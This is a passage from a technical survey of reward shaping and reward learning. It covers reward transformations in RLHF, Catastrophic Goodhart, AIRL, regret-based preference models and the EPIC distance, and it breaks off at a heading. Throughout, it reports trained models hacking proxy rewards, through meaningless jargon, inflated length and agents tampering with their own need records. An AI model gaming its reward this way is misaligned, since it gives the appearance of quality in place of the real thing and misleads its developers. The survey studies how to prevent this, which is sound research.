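Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several transformations of one reward model's scores in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They first fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on the preferred responses in a dataset of about 33,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on the same comparisons picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. They then trained the fine-tuned model with PPO for one pass through the prompts, with a weak KL penalty (β = 0.005).

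Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the results with the responses of the model before PPO. The win rates below are corrected for length because judges tend to prefer long answers.

| Reward given to PPO | Formula | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | r | 0.10% | 2,008 |
| Running standardisation | (r − μ) / s | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipping | r, kept between μ − s and μ + s | 0.00% | 3,096 |
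| Centred log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r₈₅) | 47.56% | 1,556 |
| Min-max rescaling | (r − min) / (max − min) | 66.98% | 1,159 |
| Centred sigmoid | average of σ(r − r_ref) | 70.81% | 1,207 |

Here μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores so far. For the last method, r_ref is the score of a response from the starting model to the same prompt, and the average is over ten such responses. The log-sigmoid method instead uses r₈₅, an estimate of the 85th percentile of these scores. The starting model's responses averaged 899 in length.

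With raw scores, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell to almost zero. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, the trained model produced a meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms.

The two sigmoid methods strictly preserve the order of responses to each prompt, but not the order across prompts, because each prompt has its own reference scores. Clipping creates ties, because every score above μ + s gives the same reward. Standardisation and min-max rescaling are positive affine transformations at any one moment, but their statistics drift during training. For example, a score of 3 gives a standardised reward of 2 when the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the mean later rises to 4, a score of 4 gives a reward of 0, so a higher-scoring response late in training can get a lower reward than a lower-scoring one did earlier.

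Min-max rescaling may have done so much better than standardisation because of its scale. Drift can't explain the difference, since both methods drift. If the lowest and highest scores are six standard deviations apart, min-max rewards are a sixth the size of standardised ones, which has the same effect on the KL-penalised optimum as making β six times as large. In a separate test by Fu and colleagues, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but improved the win rate. Part of the benefit of min-max rescaling may therefore come from an effectively stronger KL penalty.

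The centred sigmoid also changes the policy ordering. Suppose one policy always beats the reference score by 2, while another beats it by 8 half the time and falls short by 2 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average score, 3 against 2. After the sigmoid, the first policy averages 0.88 and the second only 0.56. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a judge will prefer the new response to the reference with probability σ(r − r_ref). Training therefore maximises a predicted win rate, and a few very high scores can't make up for many losses.

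Fu and colleagues recommend rewards that are bounded, rise quickly at first and then level off. A bound alone wasn't enough, since an uncentred sigmoid, σ(r), did much worse than one centred on the reference's reward. With a version that rose steeply only after a lead of about 3 over the reference, the policy learned slowly and later hacked the reward. All three functions are bounded and strictly increasing, so the difference in results must come from where each one is steep. The centred sigmoid is steepest where the policy starts. Moving from no lead to a lead of 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while moving from 4 to 8 adds only 0.018.

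The reward model's accuracy supports using a sigmoid. Its predicted win rates matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements fairly well up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a reward lead of 1.4. The sigmoid compresses scores above that point, which were a poor guide to quality.

### Hacking or a failing critic

The differences in the table depend partly on when training stops. Fu and colleagues report that the centred sigmoid did little to improve the best checkpoint, the saved version of the model with the highest win rate. A developer who stopped the raw-score run at the right moment would therefore have done nearly as well. During a second epoch of training, the win rate also fell under min-max rescaling but stayed high under the centred sigmoid. The centred sigmoid thus gives developers a longer period in which they can safely stop. The reward curve levels off during this period, so they can see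 when to stop without outside evaluations.

Raw scores may cause another problem besides hacking. PPO trains its critic by minimising squared errors, and Fu and colleagues suggest that very large rewards destabilise the critic's predictions and therefore the advantages. The critic's loss was indeed steadier with the centred sigmoid.

The paper's theorem adds little support because it only limits the variance of the returns to 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at the paper's setting of γ = 0.999. The paper also suggests that inflated advantages cause overly aggressive updates, but its code rescales the advantages within each batch, which counteracts the inflation. An unstable critic could still send updates in the wrong direction.

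In reward hacking, the proxy reward rises while quality falls, but if the critic fails, both can fall. Further experiments on a second dataset showed both patterns, sometimes in the same run. With A2C, a simpler relative of PPO that also uses a critic, Gemma2-2B's raw proxy reward rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while its win rate fell. The proxy reward then collapsed to about 1.7, and the win rate dropped to 0.40. With the centred sigmoid, the win rate stayed near 0.74. Under PPO, the larger Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B also showed reward hacking before their proxy rewards collapsed.

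The transformation made much less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. Gemma2-2B remained stable with both the raw and the transformed rewards. Llama3.1-8B still hacked its reward, with the win rate falling from 0.68 to 0.52 under raw scores and ending at 0.62 with the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues take the small effect as support for the critic explanation, but GRPO also ignores the scale of the rewards, which could also explain it.

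Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse under any of the algorithms, and with GRPO the version trained on raw scores finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues suspect that the model's earlier training made it less sensitive to the reward's shape. All these experiments used conversational data, on which DPO often did as well or better.

### Where the log-sigmoid comes from

The log-sigmoid method has a more formal justification. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from the probability p that a response is good, and take its logarithm as the utility. If the reward is the log odds of being good, then r = log(p/(1 − p)), so p = σ(r) and the utility is

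u = log σ(r)

The scores of a reward model trained on comparisons have no natural zero, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Wang and colleagues therefore choose a reference response and count a response as good if it beats the reference. The utility then becomes log σ(r − r_ref).

The logarithm also gives the sum of two rewards a useful meaning. If one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores safety, adding their raw scores lets a very high helpfulness score outweigh a safety failure. Adding log probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities, so if the two judgements are independent, the sum is the log probability that the response is good in both respects.

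When a response scores 4 below the reference, equal to it, 4 above it and 8 above it, the log-sigmoid of the difference is −4.02, −0.69, −0.02 and −0.0003. Improving a bad response therefore raises the reward nearly as much as it would under the raw score, but improving an already good one adds almost nothing. Under the ordinary sigmoid, improving a very bad response also adds little.

With a weak KL penalty, both the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid still leave an incentive to chase high scores. At β = 0.005, a response that scores 8 above the reference gets about 35 times as much weight in the optimal policy as an equally common response that scores 4 above it. With raw scores, the factor would be exp(800). Fu and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid still allowed hacking. One reason may be that they centred it on the 85th percentile, so it flattened at higher scores than the sigmoid did. The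 derivation doesn't specify which reference to use.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

The case for squashing is clearest when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. Whether a KL penalty can control the error depends on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly large values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

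"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any average reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the base model, some policy exceeds that reward while staying within the limit. Such a policy raises the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t. Responses with rewards above t then contribute at least c to the average, however large t is. The table shows the KL divergence for c = 10 when the base model's probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is exp(−t), which isn't.

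| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

As the threshold rises, the divergence from the base model needed for the same gain in reward falls almost to zero with the heavy tail but stays at about 10 with the light tail. If the true reward is light-tailed, the policy in the heavy-tailed case has about the same true reward as the base model because it differs so little from it, so almost all the gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

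They also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training may not find them, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested didn't seem to have any. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha and a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and require a KL divergence of more than 13. Since light-tailed reward models also lead to hacking in practice, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true quality are not independent.

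A positive affine transformation doesn't help because it leaves a heavy tail heavy. A bounded reward rules out the construction. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0024 can raise the expected reward by at most 0.035. The centred sigmoid is bounded, and the log-sigmoid removes the upper tail, which is the one that matters here.

Rewards have to be squashed before they are averaged. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function to the *average* reward and then subtracts the KL penalty. This makes things worse when errors are heavy-tailed, because a policy can use rare errors to get close to the maximum. After that, it gains only by moving closer to the base model, which gives up any real improvement.

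Squashing can also introduce errors. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a bounded reward gives a trading agent little reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. These extreme values are part of the true reward, and compressing them changes which gambles the agent prefers.

Bounding the reward doesn't prevent hacking through the reward channel either. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports on agents rewarded for reducing three internal needs, much as eating reduces hunger. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel when these rewards are added up, so an agent can't gain reward by going in circles. But agents trained with PPO in two grid-world tasks learned to tamper with the record of their needs instead of meeting them.

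### Rewards with only a few levels

Merging scores into a few levels is a more drastic way to remove gaps. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, tried this while training a 32-billion-parameter model for empathetic conversation. They fine-tuned the reward model WorldPM on pairs of responses in which the better one was usually longer. When they trained the language model against WorldPM's scores, response length rose sharply until it reached the limit.

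With raw scores, reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples. When the reward was the predicted probability of beating a fixed reference answer, it began after about 4,000. Replacing that probability with a yes-or-no reward also delayed the hacking. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no reward is harder to exploit and closer to how people compare answers.

A simpler explanation is that a yes-or-no reward slows the policy down, whether it is improving or hacking. Once a response beats the reference, making it longer doesn't increase the reward. If all the responses in a group win, or all of them lose, a method such as GRPO has nothing to learn from. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how good the responses were when the hacking began, but the comparison only measured when it began.

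Another experiment suggests that changing the levels may do little when the reward is already bounded. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve programming problems, using rewards based on either all the tests or only those with small inputs. The small-input tests let slow programs pass, so models trained on them wrote more programs that ran out of time or memory on the full tests. Training on all the tests reduced these failures but led to more wrong answers. On hard problems, the two effects nearly cancelled out, so the share solved barely changed.

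They then tried two rewards with partial credit. The first gave a program a sixth of a point for each of six increasingly strict test sets it passed. The second rose smoothly with the size of the smallest input on which the program failed. Both score fully correct programs above all others, but they also rank the incorrect ones, which a pass-or-fail reward scores equally. Both rewards produced models on the same trade-off curve as before, and the smooth one did slightly worse.

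The optimal policy under a KL penalty suggests a reason. The six-step reward is the average of six pass-or-fail rewards, so its optimal policy is a geometric mean of theirs, rescaled so the probabilities add up to one. Partial credit combines the same test results without adding information about why a program failed. Zheng and colleagues offer this only as an intuition because they trained without a KL penalty.

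Showing the model its failed programs and error statistics worked better in one setting, where it reduced both kinds of failure. The gains in other settings were smaller and less consistent.

### Does an equal ranking produce an equal agent?

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that two rewards are equivalent. Joar Skalse, first author of several papers on equivalence, treats the reward function as a specification that people have to get right. A chess program has to optimise something like a reward to far surpass people, because imitating them would keep it close to human level. Skalse expects developers to give powerful systems an explicit reward eventually, and wants to know beforehand whether their method for obtaining it is reliable. On this view, two rewards that rank policies the same way are the same specification, and how an algorithm learns from them is a separate matter.

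In a policy-gradient update, the reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. The trained network need not represent the reward at all, so Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, rejects the idea that training installs the reward function in the agent as a goal. If two equivalent rewards strengthen different computations, or the same ones in a different order, they may produce agents that pursue different things.

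Critics reply that training still selects for high reward. If a capable system could earn more by aiming at the reward itself than by doing the task, updates should favour aiming at the reward, whatever the network pursued early on. Turner answers that training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs, and an agent that already pursues the task may never try the alternative. But Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than before, because language models learn what rewards are before reinforcement learning begins.

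Skalse defends the theory as a description of the problem of optimising a reward, not of any particular algorithm, much as game theory applies to people who never calculate an equilibrium. He concedes that the theory doesn't cover whether a trained network adopts the goal its reward specifies, which may be the harder problem. The 2022 paper on hacking is closer to Turner's position than one might expect. Because learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, Skalse and colleagues recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment.

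The experiments with transformed rewards support Turner's view that the ranking doesn't determine the result of training. They measure only response quality, so they don't show that the resulting models pursue different goals. A direct test would train copies of one network on equivalent rewards until they earned the same proxy reward, then compare them in new situations where doing the task and earning the reward require different actions.

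## Rewards that are equivalent in one environment but not in another

Even an agent that optimises its reward perfectly may behave differently in a new environment depending on which of two equivalent rewards it has. Some equivalences hold only under the dynamics (the transition probabilities) for which someone established them. The earlier gamble is an example. The safe action returns 1, while the risky action returns 0 or 3 under the original reward and 1.5 either way under the redistributed one. Now suppose that the lucky outcome becomes less likely:

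| Probability of the lucky outcome | Safe action | Risky action, original reward | Risky action, redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

The two rewards agree on every policy when the transition probability is 0.5. When it is 0.3, the original reward favours the safe action, while the redistributed reward still favours the risky one. S′-redistribution preserves an average weighted by the transition probabilities, so changing them can break the equivalence.

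Optimality-preserving transformations have the same weakness. If someone builds a chute from the top exit of the five-cell world to the bottom cell, the best move from s₁ becomes up, but the earlier reward still gives −1 for moving up and 0 for moving down.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding potential-based shaping produces an equivalent reward under any dynamics, because neither guarantee depends on the transition probabilities. However, the effect of shaping on learning speed can vary between environments. A potential that equals the optimal values in one environment may slow the agent down in another.

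### Shaping that has absorbed the dynamics

The guarantee for shaping also requires the reward to depend on the next state. In a deterministic environment, the current state and action determine the next state, so a shaped reward can be written as a function of those two alone. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a reward stops being equivalent to the original when the dynamics change.

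Suppose the agent in the five-cell world presses buttons marked "up" and "down", and the designer shapes the reward with the optimal values. Moving down then gives a reward of 0, and moving up gives −0.81, −0.17 or −0.19. Then someone swaps the wires behind the buttons. If the reward depends on the cell the agent enters, moving to a lower cell still gives 0, and the agent learns to press "up". If the reward depends on the button, pressing "down" still gives 0, so the agent keeps pressing it and leaves through the top. The button-based reward combines shaping with S′-redistribution, and of the two, only shaping still preserves the optimal policy after the swap.

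### How little a learned reward may constrain behaviour

A reward learner that can't distinguish between redistributed rewards might return any of them. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues describes the worst case. Take any true reward R₁, any old dynamics τ₁, any new dynamics τ₂ and any function L of the state and action. Then some S′-redistribution of R₁ under τ₁ gives a reward R₂ with

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = L(s, a) under τ₂

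for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. R₂ fits the old data perfectly, and in the changed parts of the environment it can reward anything at all.

The proof solves two equations. In the gamble, let x be the reward for the unlucky outcome and y the reward for the lucky one. To match the old average, 0.5x + 0.5y must equal 1.5. To make the risky action worth 100 under the new dynamics, 0.7x + 0.3y must equal 100. The solution is x = 247.75 and y = −244.75. The equations would also have a solution for −100 or any other target, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

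The theorem covers any data that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, including Q-functions, optimal policies and Boltzmann-rational behaviour. Skalse and Abate add that if the dynamics differ at all between the two environments, such data can't guarantee even the right optimal policies.

As with the wrong discount factor, a small change in the environment does serious damage only if the rewards are extreme. If the lucky outcome's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.49, x must be about 4,900 for the risky action to be worth 100. If no reward moves by more than 10, the same change in probability can shift the expected reward by at most 0.2. A reward learner that penalises large values therefore has some protection when a simulator differs slightly from the real world.

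The theorem also doesn't apply to noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments, at least for transitions that were possible in the old environment, because the comparisons reveal each transition's reward. Nor does it apply if rewards are assumed not to depend on the next state, since there is then nothing to redistribute. But Skalse and colleagues note that in a deterministic environment, any shaping can still be included in a reward that depends only on the state and action, so the agent with the swapped buttons would go wrong even under this assumption.

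### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine restrict the learned reward to depend only on the current state. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the learned reward reproduces the expert's policy in one environment, then under a condition on the dynamics the two rewards are equal up to a constant. The learned reward then gives the right policy under all dynamics, except that the constant can change which policy is optimal when the agent controls the length of the episode.

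Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. The condition requires chains of links to connect all the states. The five-cell world fails this condition because every move changes the row by one. State s₁ is linked to s₃, and s₂ is linked to the two ends, but no link connects the two groups.

For example, we can add −10 to the reward in s₁ and s₃, and 9 to the reward in s₂. At γ = 0.9, this is shaping with a potential of 10 in s₁ and s₃ and 0 elsewhere, so no demonstration in the five cells can reveal the change. But if the agent can stand still in a new environment, it can collect 9 per step by staying in s₂ forever.

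They also state a converse, that any reward that gives the right optimal policies under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This seems too strong, since adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a state-only reward makes it depend on the next state but preserves the optimal policies under all dynamics.

Their method, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), trains a policy to imitate an expert while a second network learns to tell the expert's moves from the policy's. The second network contains the expression

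g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where g becomes the learned reward and h absorbs the shaping. In a deterministic environment with a state-only reward, the ideal g is the true reward and the ideal h is the optimal value function, each up to a constant.

Fu, Luo and Levine first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states. The state-only version recovered the true reward. A version that also used the action learned a shaped advantage function. After the dynamics changed, an agent trained on that function did only slightly better than random.

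When a wall in a maze was moved so that the agent had to go around the other side, only the state-only version of AIRL consistently led agents to the goal. In another test, two legs of a simulated four-legged robot were disabled and shrunk. An agent trained on the state-only reward learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, and copying the old policy gave −58.8.

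Ignoring actions lowers performance when the true reward depends on them. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose reward includes a penalty for large movements, state-only AIRL scored 892 in the original environment, compared with 1,839 for the version that used actions.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses matrix rank to analyse the condition on the dynamics under which AIRL succeeds. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares policy-optimisation methods and reports better results from a hybrid of PPO and soft actor-critic.

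### Demonstrations from several environments

Watching experts pursue the same reward in different environments can also remove the ambiguity. Each environment leaves a different set of shaped rewards possible, and the true reward must lie in all of these sets. If the dynamics differ enough, only a constant remains undetermined.

That result assumes perfect knowledge of the experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that it can fail badly with finite data. In the paper's example, an expert gets a reward of 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. Actions have no effect in one training environment and almost none in the other, so the expert acts nearly at random in both. A reward with the opposite sign explains this behaviour almost perfectly. In a third environment, where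 actions matter, an agent trained on that reward tries to leave the state where it should stay. With γ = 0.9, its return is about 4.8 below the best achievable.

They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition on the two environments with a measure of how much their dynamics differ. The more the dynamics differ, the less accurately the learner needs to fit the experts.

Choosing the environments well can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first collect demonstrations in every available environment, then repeatedly pick the environment that should reveal the most about the uncertain parts of the reward. Their algorithm learned rewards that transferred as well as the baselines' rewards, from up to five times fewer demonstrations.

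If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the worst shortfall across the available environments provably shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds. In an environment outside that set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner sees.

### Judging behaviour by where it leads

Comparisons seem to avoid many of these problems, but only if people judge a fragment by the rewards inside it. Most reward-learning methods are based on this assumption and model choices using the fragment's *partial return*, the sum of those rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also consider what could happen after the fragment ends.

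In one of their examples, one car scrapes a wall while escaping a crash, and another has touched nothing yet but is heading for a wall at high speed. The second car has the higher partial return, though most people would presumably prefer the scrape.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge fragments by *regret*, the amount by which a fragment falls short of optimal behaviour. Without discounting or randomness, it is

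regret = V*(first state) − [partial return + V*(last state)]

where V* is the optimal value function. The probability that a person prefers fragment 1 is then σ(regret₂ − regret₁). In another of their examples, every step costs 1, and two fragments of two steps lead towards the goal and away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that people choose the better one 98% of the time.

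When outcomes are random, regret is the negative of the sum of the optimal advantages along the fragment, so luck doesn't affect it. If buying a lottery ticket is a mistake, it adds the same regret whether or not the ticket wins.

A learner that assumes the regret model recovers a reward with the right optimal policies if it has unlimited comparisons from judges who follow that model. Knox and colleagues prove that partial return lacks this guarantee if choices are noiseless, trajectories vary in length or fragments contain only one transition. This is compatible with Skalse and colleagues' result that noisy comparisons determine every possible transition's reward, because they derive it by comparing a transition with an empty fragment. Knox and colleagues compare fragments of equal length, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change those comparisons.

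In a grid world, the regret model also predicted real people's choices better and led to better policies. But it assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, which is less plausible for difficult tasks.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret but a developer fits the partial-return model to their preferences, the learned function approximates the optimal advantage function instead of the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines the effects of training an agent on this function as if it were the reward.

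The exact advantage function is the reward after shaping with the optimal values and averaging over next states, so it preserves the optimal policies. Q-learning was faster with the exact advantages than with the true reward, and the learned approximation also helped. But the averaging makes the advantage depend on the old environment's dynamics, as with the swapped buttons.

Approximation errors can cause problems even if the dynamics stay the same. In an exact advantage function, the best action in every state has an advantage of 0. Equal-length comparisons don't determine this maximum, so the learned value might be 0.1 or −0.1. Without discounting, an agent that finds a loop with a positive total can collect unlimited reward by never finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent maximizes its reward by ending the episode, even when the task is to keep going.

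Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs across 90 small grid worlds. They compared agents trained on the learned function with agents that chose the action with the highest learned advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which agent did better.

Adding fragments that run past the end of an episode, where the reward is always 0, moved the learned maxima closer to 0. Subtracting each state's maximum removed the difference in performance in the 90 grid worlds, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because it could change the optimal policies if people judge by partial return. If the function is known to be an advantage function, choosing the highest-scoring action is simpler.

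They apply the same idea to chat models. Developers often train each response on its own score, even in a long conversation, which amounts to setting γ to 0. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, but reasonable if it is an advantage, because an advantage already includes the later consequences.

### Learning value as reward

The problem is worse if the reward model learns the value function itself. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) suggests that people judge a fragment by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the value they expect from the last state onwards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves what the usual method learns from such judgements.

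Their theorem covers comparisons between single transitions that begin in the same state. If these comparisons connect all the states and the data are unlimited, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Because both transitions start in the same state, people's choices depend only on the values of the states they lead to, and the model can reproduce the differences between those values only through rewards.

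A reward equal to the value function gives the agent a state's value on every visit and, unlike potential-based shaping, never subtracts that value when the agent leaves. This is similar to the bonus that led Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist to ride in circles.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state example. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where each attempt to leave succeeds only with probability ε. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or continue to the goal. The goal gives a reward of M and returns the agent to the common state. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the optimal values can be computed by hand. The table sets the common state's value to 0, since adding the same constant to every state's value makes no difference in this endless task.

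| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate state | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |
| Average per step, always moving on | 1.12 | 2.10 |
| Average per step, staying in the intermediate state | −1 | 16.8 |

An agent trained on the learned reward stays in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward. With these numbers, staying is already optimal when the reward puts a weight of about 13% on the value function and the rest on the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed positive weight on the value function, staying is optimal once M is large enough and ε small enough.

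The example works because the agent can't visit the rewarding state often but can easily remain in a state with high value and low reward. A similar pattern appeared in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards for Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The theorem about small weights covers only the three-state environment. With longer fragments, the usual method learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone.

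Marklund and Van Roy address this by fitting a reward function and a value function to the comparisons together, which also helps when people have mistaken beliefs. Suppose a person wrongly thinks that the left edge of a grid connects to the right edge, where there is treasure, and therefore prefers moves to the left. A learner that uses the regret model and the correct map would infer a large reward on the left. The bootstrapped model can instead attribute the preference to the person's value estimates, without inferring a large reward there.

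### Training a new agent on an old reward

A learned reward can train a new agent badly even when the dynamics haven't changed and the agent originally trained with it did well. In preference-based reward learning, developers usually train an agent and a reward model together, and the fragments compared come from that agent's behaviour. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested whether the reward works for a new agent by freezing the reward model, training an agent from scratch on it and measuring that agent's true return.

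The experiment used HalfCheetah and a simulated judge whose preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model. The number of comparisons was fixed at 2,000, while the original agent's total training varied up to 8 million steps. Each training length had ten learned reward models, with five new agents trained on each. Training the original agents for longer improved their performance but worsened that of the new agents.

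McKinney and colleagues suggest that the comparisons became too one-sided. With 8 million steps, nearly all the fragments came from an agent that already ran well, whereas with 1 million they covered the range from bad to good much more evenly. A new agent starts with clumsy movements, and a reward model trained on few of them guides it poorly.

Another experiment used a grid world with two rooms, where the agent should stay in the inner one. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the data hardly constrained the rewards there. Across 20 random seeds with a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and got a true return near zero. Some networks had assigned spuriously high rewards to the outer room, so the new agents trained on them went there.

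Averaging five reward networks solved the problem in this grid world. The networks make different errors in unfamiliar states, so averaging partly cancels them. Every new agent then did at least as well as its original. The original agents' performance hardly changed, so testing only those agents would not have shown the difference.

In a smaller grid world, training the original agent for longer did not make retraining fail more often. McKinney and colleagues caution that their environments and rewards were simple, and that retraining may fail for other reasons in more complex tasks. No one seems to have directly replicated the work, so it remains unclear how common the problem is with larger models.

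## Measuring the distance between two rewards

McKinney and colleagues judged learned rewards by training new agents on them, which is the usual method. It is slow, and a poor result can mean either that the reward is bad or that the algorithm failed to optimise a good one. A good result can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers place A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward correctly goes to A, but if someone later blocks the way to A, it goes to C, the worst of the three. Comparing the two rewards directly would have revealed the mistake without any training.

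### Why subtraction misleads

Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how differently two rewards rank policies, as Skalse and colleagues explain in *STARC*. To calculate it, we subtract one reward from the other on every transition, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. If we multiply a reward by 1,000, it ranks policies as before, but the result is very far from the original. If we multiply a reward by 0.001, the result and its negative are very close together, yet they rank policies in opposite orders.

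Shaping causes the same problem. Suppose an agent chooses at each step whether to be in room A or room B next. The original reward gives 1 for going from A to B. The second reward adds shaping to the original, using a potential of 0 in A and 10 in B, with γ = 0.9. The third gives 1 for staying in B.

| Move | Original | Shaped | Staying in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 0 |
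| B to A | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| B to B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The agent should walk back and forth forever under the first two rewards, but go to B and stay there under the third. Yet the original is 13.5 away from the shaped reward and only 1.4 from the third when distance is measured by subtraction.

The distance between rewards should be a *pseudometric*, which can be zero between two different rewards and so can treat equivalent rewards as the same. As with an ordinary distance, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third reward is never shorter than the direct route. The detour rule helps when the true reward is hard to query. A researcher can build one substitute that is within 0.01 of the true reward and compare every learned reward with the substitute, which adds an error of at most 0.01.

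### EPIC, step by step

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such distance that doesn't require training a policy, called *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC). Computing it takes two steps.

The first step removes shaping by converting each reward to a *canonical form*, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping. Let m(x) be the average reward for leaving state x with a random action towards a random next state, and let M be the average of m over all states. The canonical form is

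C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

If a designer raises the potential of s by 1, m(s) and the reward for leaving s both fall by 1, so subtracting m(s) cancels the change. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

In the two rooms, the original reward has m(A) = 0.5, m(B) = 0 and M = 0.25. The shaped reward has m(A) = 5, m(B) = −5.5 and M = −0.25. The canonical forms are:

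| Move | Original | Shaped | Staying in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | −0.275 | −0.275 | −0.225 |
| A to B | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| B to A | 0.225 | 0.225 | −0.725 |
| B to B | −0.225 | −0.225 | 0.725 |

The second step removes scale. EPIC computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms and converts it to the *Pearson distance*, √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. The original reward has a correlation of 1 with the shaped reward, which gives a distance of 0, and a correlation of −0.38 with the third reward, which gives a distance of 0.83.

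The correlation is an average over transitions, so someone has to choose how to weight them. Gleave and colleagues call these weights the *coverage distribution*. In the example, all four moves count equally. In a large environment, the distribution usually comes from recorded behaviour, such as that of an agent acting at random.

A small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. If policy π_A is optimal under R_A and π_B is optimal under R_B, then the loss under R_A from using π_B is at most

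16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖ measures the size of the rewards. K has to be large enough that neither optimal policy, at any time step, makes any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does. If the distribution leaves out a transition that one of these policies makes, no K is large enough and the guarantee disappears. The transition probabilities don't appear in the canonical form, so the bound holds for any dynamics, with a suitable K.

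### What EPIC predicted

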